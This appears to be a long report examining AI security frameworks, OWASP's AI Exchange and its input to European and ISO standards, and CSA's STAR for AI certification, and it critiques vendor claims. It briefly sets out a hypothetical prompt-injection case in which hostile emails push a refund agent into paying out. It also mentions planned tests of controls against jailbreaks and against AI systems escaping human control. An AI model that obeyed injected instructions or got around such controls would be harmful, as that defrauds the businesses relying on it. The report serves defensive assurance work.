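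Getting listed on the ecosystem page takes little effort. Anyone building on the framework can open an issue or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository. The page doesn't require a test, an audit or even a completed self-assessment, and it has no notice that a listing isn't an endorsement. Someone has to accept a pull request before it takes effect, but the page doesn't include the criteria for accepting one.

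Under the open licence, vendors can also change the framework without joining anything. Gamut's *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)*, part of its product documentation, has the same five elements and the Intern level, but bases promotion partly on a trust score, which isn't one of Woodruff's gates. A buyer comparing two "Senior" agents should therefore ask each vendor which version of the framework it used, what the promotion thresholds were and who approved the promotion. CSA could make this easier by requiring every company on the ecosystem page to publish an assessment as detailed as Microsoft's, including the gaps.

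## The OWASP AI Exchange and its route into formal standards

Josh Woodruff's framework went from a blog post to a CSA specification in under three months. Rob van der Veer's guide to AI security has taken longer, but its contributors have supplied text for a published international standard and a draft European one. Van der Veer, who works for the Software Improvement Group (SIG), a company that analyses other organisations' software, started the guide at OWASP in October 2022. The European draft could eventually give AI vendors a legal advantage, which no OWASP Top 10 can do.

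### From guide to flagship

The guide became the OWASP AI Exchange a year after it began. According to CIO Influence's *Advancing AI Security Together The Mission of OWASP AI Exchange*, it drew from the start on a threat model from a company, SIG. It catalogues threats and controls, and has grown to 383 pages. Unlike a Top 10, it tries to cover every threat to every kind of AI, including systems that follow hand-written rules. Pellory's engineers could answer questions about their refund agent to find which threats apply to it, then look up controls for each.

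The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* describes the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The project's *AI Security Overview* makes a stronger claim, calling the guide "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security.

The AI Exchange's licence helped its text get into formal standards. It requires neither share-alike terms nor credit, so a standards committee can copy a paragraph, change it and charge for the document. OWASP's Top 10 lists have share-alike terms, which bodies that sell their standards could hardly accept.

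OWASP's board made the Exchange a flagship project in March 2025. A month earlier it had still held the lower "Incubator" status. Steve Springett, then the board's vice chair, asked OWASP's project committee to review the promotion in *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Springett, 2025). Björn Kimminich replied for the committee that flagship status had nothing to do with a project's maturity, and that the decision belonged to the board alone because "strategic or political factors" were in play. Springett pointed out that the committee's charter still gave it the job of evaluating such requests, then said he would take the motion to the board himself. The label therefore shows that OWASP considers the Exchange important, not that reviewers found the guide mature. The European work probably helped, since OWASP's director of projects had offered to explain the "standardization / legislative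 reasons" for the promotion.

### Who writes it and who decides

Anyone can propose an edit on GitHub, raise an issue or write to the leaders. People who want to become authors apply, go through screening and join a closed Slack channel. Van der Veer is the lead editor, and the other two leaders come from Zenjin AI and Accenture.

On its contributor page, the OWASP AI Exchange asks contributors to disclose any connection with a tool or article they cite and to label substantial use of AI. These are good rules, and MITRE could benefit from adopting the one on disclosure. But the page doesn't describe a vote or explain who settles disagreements. This matters more than it would for most guides because the Exchange claims to represent "the consensus" on AI security. Changes to the text are publicly recorded on GitHub, but some of the arguments behind them presumably take place in the closed channel.

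Reported numbers of contributors to the Exchange vary. Van der Veer gave OWASP's board a figure of 35 experts in May 2024 and 50 that July. The certification company EXIN now credits more than 165 practitioners, and the Exchange describes an authors' group of over 170 "carefully selected experts", but its contributor page lists 83 people from 25 countries.

These figures probably measure different things. The larger ones appear to count everyone the project has admitted as an author, while the 83 are people it credits with specific work, from whole sections down to "added selective amnesia". If so, more than half of the authors have no listed contribution, though some may have forgotten to add themselves, since the page invites anyone missing to edit it. EXIN's statement that 165 people "developed" the guide is still generous, because even 12 of the 83 are listed only for reviewing the European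 draft standard in the summer of 2026, rather than for writing the guide.

The 83 people include staff from AI security vendors such as HiddenLayer and Straiker, OpenAI, the banks BNP Paribas and UBS, and a US national laboratory. They are a more varied group than OWASP's sponsors, though a few people clearly did much of the work.

### How OWASP got a place on the committee

CEN and CENELEC write European standards. Van der Veer originally sat on the cybersecurity working group of their joint AI committee, JTC 21, for the Netherlands. He wrote in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's public board mailing list, that OWASP's involvement had until then "depended completely" on him (van der Veer, 2024).

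OWASP applied for official liaison status in January 2024. The European countries voted to approve the request after six weeks, and OWASP then signed an agreement. It pays about $700 a year for each working group, less than a tenth of the cheapest sponsorship of its own GenAI project. In return it can read the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings, but it can't vote. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, countries voted and commented on a sister standard, while liaison organisations could only comment. JTC 21 had 17 organisations with partner or liaison status at the time, including a consumer group and the European trade union confederation.

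Van der Veer gave the board two reasons for applying. The committee needed outside experts on a difficult subject, and the role offered "great exposure for OWASP". He also said some people at CEN and CENELEC had not always taken OWASP seriously because it isn't an official standards body. He expected that liaison status would stop them from seeing OWASP's text as something "Rob and his team" had prepared.

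The board's concerns were more practical, with Bil Corry, the treasurer, asking whether OWASP needed a committee, a mailing list or a call for volunteers, and who would direct any volunteers. In July the board decided to set up a project to coordinate OWASP's links with standards bodies. Van der Veer asked to be left out of it so he could concentrate on the technical work, and suggested two other people. OWASP now also has an ISO Liaison Working Group, so it has taken some steps towards relying on more than one person.

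The Exchange still relies heavily on van der Veer. An OWASP speaker biography describes him as creator of the Exchange, co-editor of the European standard, OWASP's official liaison to CEN and CENELEC, and chief AI officer at SIG. He can therefore help write a passage for the Exchange, submit it for the standard on OWASP's behalf, and then edit that standard. Few people know both AI security and standards work well, so some overlap is probably unavoidable, and EU member states elected him as co-editor. The main safeguard is that standards bodies from 34 countries can reject the standard.

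### The European draft

By February 2025 the Exchange's contributors had supplied text for both standards. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board that the European working group had approved its version and sent it to the European Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February. He proposed a March press release explaining that practitioners keep standards from being "made in an ivory tower", and board members welcomed the idea.

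The formal draft took another 15 months. CEN and CENELEC submitted it for public enquiry, the stage at which countries vote and comment, on 7 May 2026. *prEN 18282* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) lists August 2025 as the due date for that step. The German enquiry ran until 15 July, according to Germany's standards body, DIN (2026). That summer, 17 of the Exchange's listed contributors helped review the draft. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

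The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. A vendor would work through it roughly as follows:

1. Describe the system, what in it needs protecting and how customers will use it.
2. Identify its weaknesses and the threats that could exploit them, and decide which risks matter.
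3. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack.
4. Test the system, including with hostile inputs, and document all of this.

The draft covers attacks including poisoned data, poisoned models, misleading inputs and theft of confidential information. Its clause on threats specific to generative AI is about a page long, while data poisoning alone takes up more than two pages. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but a vendor of AI agents will probably find more practical help in the Exchange, which is also free.

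The draft states that following the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also lets a vendor replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure if the vendor justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field where techniques change every few months, but two vendors could follow the same standard with very different safeguards, and a buyer would have to read each vendor's justifications to tell them apart.

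The summer's comments on prEN 18282 may come too late for its first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards. If countries approve a draft at the enquiry, the two bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a serious gap found in July could remain in the published standard. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards develop (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). OWASP's part in the process is unusually easy to follow because its mailing list is public.

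### The international standard

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October, four years after work began. The slow pace annoyed at least one specialist. Shortly before publication, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* expressed hope that the standard would emerge from ISO's "sausage machine" that year and noted how much AI had changed since 2022.

It explains how attackers can exploit AI systems, what the consequences may be and which measures can help, according to the abstract that ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* reproduces. This is guidance and not a list of requirements, so a vendor can use it but has no pass mark to meet. "Certified to ISO/IEC 27090" should make a buyer suspicious. (ISO/IEC 42001, which does have requirements, is about how a company manages AI.)

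### Did the Exchange contribute 70 pages?

The Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. EXIN says on its certificate website that the Exchange contributed "40+ pages" to the AI Act.

Both drafts are shorter than 70 pages. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), prEN 18282 has 57 pages, and the 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), has 46. The Exchange may well have submitted 70 pages to each committee, but the committees can't have kept all 70 in that form. They may have cut the text or laid it out more tightly.

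EXIN's 40 pages would fill about 70 percent of prEN 18282. The clauses with instructions for vendors take up only 26 pages, and the rest is mostly definitions, annexes and front matter. The 40-page figure is therefore more plausible as a measure of input than of the text that remains in the document.

The OWASP AI Exchange claims on its home page to have "shaped" both documents. This is believable given van der Veer's role and the board's correspondence, but the page counts measure only how much the Exchange sent. Someone could check the claim by comparing the Exchange's public edit history with the standards, although the European draft alone costs about €150. The comparison is harder because the licence lets a committee use the text without crediting it. The Exchange would settle the matter by publishing what it submitted, with dates.

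### What a harmonised standard gives a vendor

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write prEN 18282, and it can make the finished document a harmonised standard by citing it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, this means a regulator treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise, as Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains.

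The AI Act treats tools that screen job applicants as high-risk, so a company selling a CV-scoring model like the recruiter's one David C used to explain prompt injection would have to show that the model resists attacks. If there is a harmonised standard, the company can point to each requirement it met, and the regulator would need a reason to disagree. Otherwise, the company must work out what the law requires and persuade the regulator that it has complied. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company may still choose another route. The presumption of conformity covers only the parts of the law that the standard deals with, and the regulator can still check whether the company followed the standard.

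This is a bigger reward than any other framework so far has offered, but vendors can't claim it yet. CEN and CENELEC warn on the draft's cover that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. Even after publication, the Commission will still have to cite the standard. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports the approval of a standard on quality management, but places the Commission's citation later in the year. EXIN says the requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, so a standard published in January 2027 would leave some vendors less than a year to use it.

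Pellory would probably gain no legal benefit from following the standard, because the AI Act doesn't treat paying refunds as a high-risk task. It could still follow the standard voluntarily, and its sales staff could then truthfully mention the AI Act to shops that don't know the difference between voluntary and required compliance.

Buyers could also confuse the draft with ETSI EN 304 223, a separate European standard published in January 2026 with 13 principles for securing AI, described in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). A vendor that says it meets "the European standard for AI security" should give the standard's number.

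### EXIN's certificate for people

In September 2026 EXIN launched the AI Security Professional certificate, which it built on the Exchange and which certifies individuals rather than products or companies. Candidates have 90 minutes to answer 40 questions and need 26 correct answers (65 percent) to pass. EXIN calls the level "advanced" but requires no previous qualification or experience. For each question, candidates read a description of a system and a threat and make a decision. The subjects range from threat modelling and controls to privacy law.

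If Pellory employed someone with the certificate, a shop would know that this person had understood much of the Exchange, but not whether Pellory had let them change anything. Candidates can study the guide for free, and anyone can use it without the certificate.

EXIN also presents the certificate as an answer to regulation, and urges candidates to get it "before the market makes it mandatory". It quotes Article 4 of the AI Act, which requires companies to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The quoted text does not require an exam, and a company could presumably comply with ordinary training.

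EXIN's *The AI security certification the market will ask for* includes a table comparing its certificate with three "other AI security certifications", ISACA's AAISM, CompTIA's SecAI+ and CAISP. EXIN argues that these are narrower or harder to enter. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence because EXIN sells one of the certificates being compared. EXIN also claims that its certificate is the only one in AI security mapped to a set of European job profiles, which is a small distinction because EXIN helped develop those profiles.

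The certificate's close ties to the Exchange are in tension with OWASP's neutrality. EXIN's press release, *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026), states clearly that OWASP endorses no certification provider and that EXIN developed the certificate independently, with the Exchange's "awareness". But van der Veer, who founded and leads the Exchange, wrote the courseware, and EXIN's website describes the certificate as jointly developed with SIG, his employer. It also cites his role as co-editor of the European standard as its evidence that the certificate fits the AI Act. The printed certificate reads "based on the OWASP AI Exchange". OWASP's brand rules permit such a plain reference, but many employers will read it as approval.

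The Exchange tells its contributors that OWASP's AI projects "should not promote commercial tools, companies, or individuals". That rule covers the guide's content, so it doesn't stop the founder, van der Veer, from helping to develop a paid exam elsewhere. His involvement is reasonable to defend, since he knows the material best and the text is free. A competitor could use it to build a rival exam, though without the founder's name. Nobody has to buy anything to follow the Exchange, which makes the case milder than the 2017 web Top 10, where an author proposed a requirement that his company's product would help to meet. The Exchange could at least disclose van der Veer's work on the certificate on its contributor page, where his entry mentions only his employer and his role in the project.

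OWASP is also partly involved in this market, as its board discussed its own certification programme for software developers in *June 2026 Videoconference* (2026). Certifying people is consistent with its refusal to certify products, but buyers may find it harder to remember what OWASP never approves.

### MOSAIC and the maps between frameworks

The Exchange also convened the meeting that created MOSAIC, the group of seven organisations that agreed in April to coordinate their guidance. Earlier cooperation had been mostly between pairs of organisations. For example, in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) announced to the board that CoSAI had sent OWASP an invitation.

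The meeting almost lost its venue. In late March, van der Veer told the board that nobody at OWASP had signed the contract, although the Exchange's own sponsors were paying (*Need signing contact*, 2026). Springett, by then the chair, replied that OWASP had recently lost two employees and that board members had no authority to sign. OWASP's executive director apologised two days later. An organisation this short of staff may struggle to look after a coordination project for seven bodies.

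Besides common definitions, the members agreed to share their plans in a standard format and to set rules for admitting others, according to the SANS Institute. Van der Veer had listed MITRE among the organisations he was bringing together, but it isn't one of the seven founders. Its absence is a significant gap because many vendors map their products to MITRE's ATLAS framework.

*MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026), written on 7 May, describes what might come of MOSAIC, an attempt to end the competition between frameworks. At worst, it would be a map of a few initiatives with some terms to agree on. At best, it would help the field speak with "one voice". Van der Veer also asked the board to expedite the project's GitHub repository because he didn't want another member to start one first, and called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". There was apparently some competition over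 who would host the project. Springett replied that OWASP's staff were handling the request.

MOSAIC's most concrete product at its launch was a shared taxonomy, which the Exchange brought to the meeting in a test version. It runs on OpenCRE, an OWASP catalogue of common security requirements that van der Veer helped to found. Each framework links its items to the common requirements, and through them to the other frameworks. Linking 25 frameworks directly would take 300 tables, one for every pair, but linking each to a shared catalogue takes only 25. The links are less precise, however, because two controls can share a requirement such as "filter inputs" and still involve quite different measures. The taxonomy shows which documents discuss the same subject, but it doesn't make them define "risk" in the same way. A definition that all seven members had adopted in their own documents would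 be better evidence that MOSAIC works.

OWASP's other flagship AI project, the Gen AI Security Project, published its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) on 1 September. The crosswalk links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST, ISO and MITRE. It could save days for an engineer who has to satisfy several frameworks at once. But OWASP now has two projects mapping much of the same material, five months after MOSAIC's members set out to reduce duplication. Both maps will need frequent revision, partly because ATLAS changes every month.

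The crosswalk could also let a vendor repeat one weak coverage claim across many frameworks. Suppose Pellory installs a phrase filter and marks prompt injection as "covered". It could then follow the links from that entry and advertise that its agent aligns with controls in a dozen or more frameworks, even though a stranger's email would be as likely to trigger a refund as before.

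## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls and its STAR for AI registry

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) writes the AI Controls Matrix, a large set of controls for AI systems. It also runs STAR for AI (STAR stands for Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a programme with a public registry of companies that have answered questions about those controls or passed an audit. OWASP, by contrast, publishes risks and controls but doesn't certify the companies that claim to deal with them. CSA launched STAR for AI in October 2025, modelling it on its older registry for cloud services (CSA, 2025). It has since changed the requirements for the audited level.

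### Who wrote the matrix, and who has to follow it

CSA published *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) in July 2025 with 243 controls. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 controls in 18 domains. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), CSA supplies the controls with advice for implementers and auditors, mappings to other frameworks, and the AI-CAIQ questionnaire, which has 320 questions.

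*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* credits the matrix to AI and security professionals who worked by consensus. Some of them work for vendors. For example, *Cloud Security Alliance's brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)*, by the security company Precize, announces that CSA had named the company as a contributor. A vendor would gain less from adding a control it favours to the matrix's 247 than from moving a risk to the top of an OWASP list, but fewer readers would notice the added control.

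CSA assigns each control to one owner or to several who share it. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, lists the five possible owners. The table shows how they might divide up least privilege, the principle that each user or program should have only the access its work requires. The duties are examples for Pellory and its refund agent.

| Owner | In Pellory's case | Possible duty |
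|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | The company that rents out the servers | Keep one customer from reaching another's data |
| Model provider | The developer of the language model | Limit which staff can alter the model |
| Orchestrated service provider | The platform that connects the model to tools | Let Pellory restrict the tools the model can call |
| Application provider | Pellory | Allow only order searches and refunds up to £200 |
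| AI customer | A shop | Decide which employees can raise the £200 cap |

No single party could carry out all of these duties. The model's developer can't cap refunds at a shop it doesn't know about, and Pellory can't stop a shop from giving every employee the manager's password. A buyer should therefore check which duties a vendor has left to its customers.

### From a control to the evidence for it

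In the questionnaire, least privilege would be a yes-or-no question about whether Pellory gives users and programs only the access they need. Pellory would answer yes and explain that the agent's account can search orders and pay refunds, that ordinary code rejects any refund above £200, and that each shop decides who can change the cap.

An auditor would want to see the account's actual permissions. If they included deleting customer records, Pellory's "yes" would be wrong, even if it had described the refund cap well. The auditor could also pick a few recent changes to the permissions, ask who approved them, and watch an engineer attempt a £5,000 refund from a test account.

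Companies can easily give vague answers to the questionnaire. It has 320 questions for 247 controls, so if every control has at least one question, at least 174 have only one. CSA also lets a company answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents them and sets dates for fixing them (*Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, 2025). This encourages companies to disclose problems, but a buyer who only counts the yeses will miss them.

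### The levels of STAR for AI

| Level | What CSA receives | Who checks it | CSA's fee | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: self-assessment | The company's answers to the AI-CAIQ | Nobody outside the company | None listed | 1 year |
| 1: Valid-AI-ted | The same answers | CSA's automated scoring tool | $595, or free for corporate members | 1 year |
| 2: certification | Answers that passed the scoring, and one or two ISO certificates | An accredited certification body, plus the scoring tool | €600 to €12,000 | 3 years |
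| 2: attestation | Answers that passed the scoring, and a SOC 2 report that covers the matrix | An accredited assessment firm, plus the scoring tool | $650 to $13,300 | 1 year |

The validity periods come from CybersecTools' *BARR Advisory CSA STAR*, which describes the cloud programme, and the AI levels probably have the same ones. The fees come from CSA's general STAR price list, *Submit to the STAR Registry*. Level 2 fees rise with the number of employees within the audit's scope. If Pellory had 40 employees in scope, CSA would charge it €2,100 for a certificate, or €1,680 if it were a corporate member. The auditor would charge separately.

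Valid-AI-ted uses a language model to grade the vendor's written answers. CSA (2025) says that a pass means the answers met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The tool can detect if Pellory's answers omit who approves changes to permissions. But it doesn't inspect the agent, so a clear description of a refund cap that nobody has installed could score as well as a true one. CSA hopes to fix this eventually with a registry, described in *Valid-AI-ted*, that would continuously draw evidence from systems' settings and logs.

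The fee covers up to ten attempts in a year, with detailed feedback. When CSA introduced the tool for cloud services, it gave its members unlimited attempts. If a weak set of answers had a 20 percent chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, a vendor would have an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The feedback should also help the vendor improve its answers between attempts, which is good if it improves its controls too but misleading if it changes only the wording.

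The public can read the submitted questionnaire and see the badge, but the tool's scores for each question and domain go privately to the vendor, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing*. A company that barely passed gets the same badge as one with excellent answers. CSA could publish the domain scores at almost no cost to show buyers which answers to read most carefully.

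### How level 2 changed

CSA has used "level 2" for two rather different things. In the first version, which opened on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a pass from Valid-AI-ted. The certificate meant that an accredited certifier had audited how the company managed AI, but level 2 didn't require an auditor to check the company's answers about CSA's own controls.

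A year later, CSA closed this gap. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, describes three routes to certification, all of which still require a pass from Valid-AI-ted:

- ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, plus the AI Controls Matrix
- ISO/IEC 42001 plus the matrix
- both ISO standards plus the matrix, which CSA calls the broadest option

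A company can instead extend a SOC 2 examination to cover AI controls. According to CSA's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing*, companies on the certification routes should have an accredited certifier extend their ISO certification to include the matrix. CSA's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) gives certifiers a scale for judging how maturely a company manages each area of the matrix. CSA's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the result to the registry, so a company can't submit its own certification.

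These are real improvements, but buyers can now learn less from "level 2" alone about what a company passed. A company can earn it through ISO/IEC 27001 without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and companies that earned it under the original rules may never have had an auditor look at the matrix. CSA could end the confusion by adding the year of the rules to the badge.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

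ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from Estonia's standards body, EVS. KPMG (2025) describes an AI management system as a structured set of policies, processes and controls that an organisation uses to govern its AI, covering who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks and how they monitor systems in use.

If Pellory applied, the certifier would ask whether someone had assessed the danger of hostile emails, who had decided what to do about it, and whether anyone had later checked that the decision still made sense. Pellory might have decided on a phrase filter, a £200 cap and a monthly review of refunds. That plan could meet the standard even if a determined stranger could regularly extract £199, because the standard doesn't require the certifier to attack the agent. CSA says in *Demonstrate Trusted AI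 Security with STAR for AI* that ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that "the management system exists", and offers the matrix as the source of more specific controls.

The certificate still has some value that an attack test lacks. A test result starts to go out of date when the vendor changes the model, but a company with a working management system should have someone whose job is to notice the change and order another test.

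ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for certifiers. It covers impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' technical knowledge of AI, among other subjects (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is fit to audit AI management. A buyer can look up a vendor's certificate in IAF CertSearch, which ISO describes as the global database of accredited management system certifications.

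Buyers should also check which services a certificate names, because they can't rely on it for any others. When AWS announced its accredited certification in November 2024, it covered only four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS passed its first yearly follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings, but that result is not evidence of how any of the four services performs under attack.

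### Who has reached level 2

Microsoft and Zendesk became the first two holders of the level 2 certification on the day it opened. Andesite (2026), which sells AI software for security teams, announced on 28 January that it was the third company to earn it. Theta Lake (2026), which monitors workplace communications for compliance problems, announced its own on 20 May. There are at least four holders and may well be more, since Catugal's article on the new routes gives no total. All four announced their status before CSA launched those routes in November.

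Some holders overstated what the first version of level 2 involved. Zendesk wrote that it requires a "comprehensive, independent third-party audit" of a company's AI security, governance and risk controls, and that evaluators had "tested and confirmed" its approach. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014), which dates from the early years of the cloud registry, describes the company's level 2 as "ValidAIted AI CAIQ + ISO/IEC 42001". Zendesk had therefore passed an audit of how it manages AI, but it had written its own answers about security controls, and CSA's tool had graded them.

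Andesite likewise credited its certification to an "independent assessment" of its AI security, risk management and governance. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Andesite* (2024), like Zendesk's, shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry, dated 19 December 2025, and a scored questionnaire, dated three days later. Andesite also holds level 2 in CSA's cloud programme, for which an auditor did examine security controls. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) gave the most accurate description of the three, saying that the achievement pairs ISO/IEC 42001 certification with CSA's "transparency artifacts".

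Theta Lake went further, claiming to deliver "the most secure, trustworthy, and auditable AI capabilities in the industry". Level 2 doesn't rank companies, so it can't support the word "most". Theta Lake also introduced a detector for indirect prompt injections in the same release, and a reader could easily take the certification as evidence of how well the detector works.

The registry's layout has also caused confusion. An earlier version of CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under the heading "STAR Level 2", although a certificate alone has never been enough to qualify for STAR for AI Level 2. The listings for Andesite and Zendesk now show such certificates much more clearly, under "Partner Entries". CSA added another outside certificate, AIUC-1, to the registry in June 2026 (CSA, 2026).

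Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) complained in May that companies selling security for AI agents were conspicuously absent from the registry, even though they sell the kinds of control CSA was trying to define. The gap narrowed slightly in August, when Trustethica, which sells software that monitors what companies' AI does, joined. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica* (2026) shows a scored self-assessment based on version 1.1 of the matrix. Zendesk's answers, from November 2025, were based on the previous questionnaire and were still listed when they were about a year old.

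### The AI Trustworthy Pledge

CSA also has an AI Trustworthy Pledge, which Tripwire describes as a voluntary commitment to safety, transparency, ethics and privacy. A company only has to sign it, without being audited or answering the 320 questions. Signatories can display a digital badge and appear on a public list. CSA calls the pledge a "precursor" to level 1, and *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), its guide to certification, presents it as a starting point for companies that aren't ready for the rest.

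A pledge can be useful because journalists and customers can quote it back at a company that breaks it, but it's easy to mistake for part of the certification. *AI Governance*, a page by the security assessment company Coalfire, lists the pledge first among the three main components of CSA's programme, ahead of the matrix. Andesite correctly called the pledge a public commitment, but mentioned it immediately after saying that its certifications showed that its product met the expectations of highly regulated customers, so a hurried reader would probably count the pledge as another credential.

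Pellory could take advantage of this without writing anything false. "Pellory has joined CSA's trustworthy AI initiative, whose STAR programme offers independent certification" would be true on the day it signed, but it could lead readers to connect Pellory with a certification it doesn't have. A shop can check whether Pellory is in the STAR registry and at what level.

### Should the author of the controls also run the register?

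It is convenient for one body to both write the controls and run the registry. If 200 shops each sent their own questionnaire to 50 software suppliers, the suppliers would have to answer 10,000 questionnaires. With a shared registry, each supplier fills in just one, and the shops can compare answers to identical questions. According to Security Boulevard, this is the main reason CSA's cloud registry succeeded. CSA can also revise a control, its question and the instructions to auditors together, whereas with separate owners, auditors might still be using last year's version of the control.

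Because the registry entries are public, outsiders can check both the companies and CSA. Anyone can compare Zendesk's description of its audit with what the registry lists. Pellory's competitors would never see false answers it sent privately to each shop, but if it published them in the registry, a former employee or a rival could point out that the refund cap doesn't exist.

The arrangement also gives CSA reasons to be lenient. Certification and attestation fees fund the STAR programme, and CSA earns nothing from a level 2 certificate that an auditor refuses to issue. CSA also sells the membership that makes scoring free and cuts certification fees by a fifth. At least two of the four known level 2 holders, Zendesk and Andesite, are also CSA members and volunteers. Both hold a CSA trustmark for corporate members that volunteer regularly and employ someone with CSA's cloud security certificate.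 Breakout Learning, a smaller company with a level 1 AI entry, says it takes part in CSA's AI safety working group and has reviewed an update to the cloud questionnaire.

None of this shows that CSA has been lenient with any vendor. The fees are modest for a company like Microsoft, and under the new rules outside auditors make the most important judgements. Vendors also pay those auditors, which is normal for certification, and accreditation bodies exist partly to limit the harm this can cause. The conflict of interest is probably greatest for Valid-AI-ted, because CSA writes the questions, sets the pass mark, runs the grader and collects the fee.

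CSA's cloud registry has attracted many companies in more than a decade, but publishing their self-assessments evidently didn't make all of them good. The registry had 1,000 entries in September 2020, according to *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk STAR Registry Reaches Significant Milestone*, and CSA reported 1,500 in November 2021. By May 2026 Security Boulevard counted more than 3,400 assessments, although one company can have several. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that the quality of the self-assessments had varied and that readers often had to interpret them. CSA responded by introducing Valid-AI-ted to grade them in June 2025, when Zendesk had already been in the registry for 11 years.

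The registry's popularity doesn't show that listed companies are safer. Researchers could compare security breaches at listed companies with those at similar unlisted ones, though careful companies may be more likely to join. CSA could run a quicker check by having auditors examine a random sample of the "yes" answers that Valid-AI-ted has passed and publishing how many were true.

CSA plans to add tests against attack. In April 2026 its AI safety foundation announced a Catastrophic Risk Annex to STAR for AI, covering dangers such as a system that escapes human control. According to Security Boulevard, the first phase defines controls for these dangers that auditors can check, and the second develops tests of whether the controls still work during jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and when attempts to undo an agent's actions fail. Pilot assessments with AI laboratories,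 cloud companies and other businesses come next, and the foundation aims to publish registry entries by the end of 2027. Some of the companies that fail may be CSA members, and if the foundation publishes failures too, buyers will be able to see how it treats them.

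## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents linked to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certificate in 2025. To get it, a vendor must let outsiders attack a particular agent, then let them repeat the attacks at least every three months. Level 2 of STAR for AI doesn't require any such attacks. Vendors that pass can insure against their agents' mistakes. AIUC is involved in almost every step, from writing the standard to selling the insurance, and critics think this gives one company too many conflicting interests.

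### The company

AIUC's founders come from both AI and insurance. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product hire. Rajiv Dattani led work on insurance as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, then became chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Brandon Wang previously started a consumer underwriting business. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that they had raised $15 million in a round led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested.

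Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reports a later round of $40 million, which agrees with the €34 million in TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. This brings AIUC's total funding to about $55 million. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* lists the name as a trading name of Caliber Labs, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose).

Kvist argues that insurance can make agents safer, as it did with cars. Drivers get better rates if their cars have airbags. Vendors should likewise get better terms if their agents pass an audit, Kvist reasons, which would give them a reason to improve without waiting for a regulator. Kvist also told Goldman that the market for insuring agents would reach $500 billion by 2030, an ambitious forecast given that the first policy dates from February 2026.

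### Who contributes, and who endorses the result

AIUC develops the standard with a consortium of companies' security chiefs. The consortium had more than 60 members in February, according to the auditing firm Schellman (2026), and more than 250 by August, according to KPMG (2026), which was joining it. Most members therefore joined after AIUC had begun certifying agents, so the size of the consortium is better evidence of interest in the standard than of how many people wrote it.

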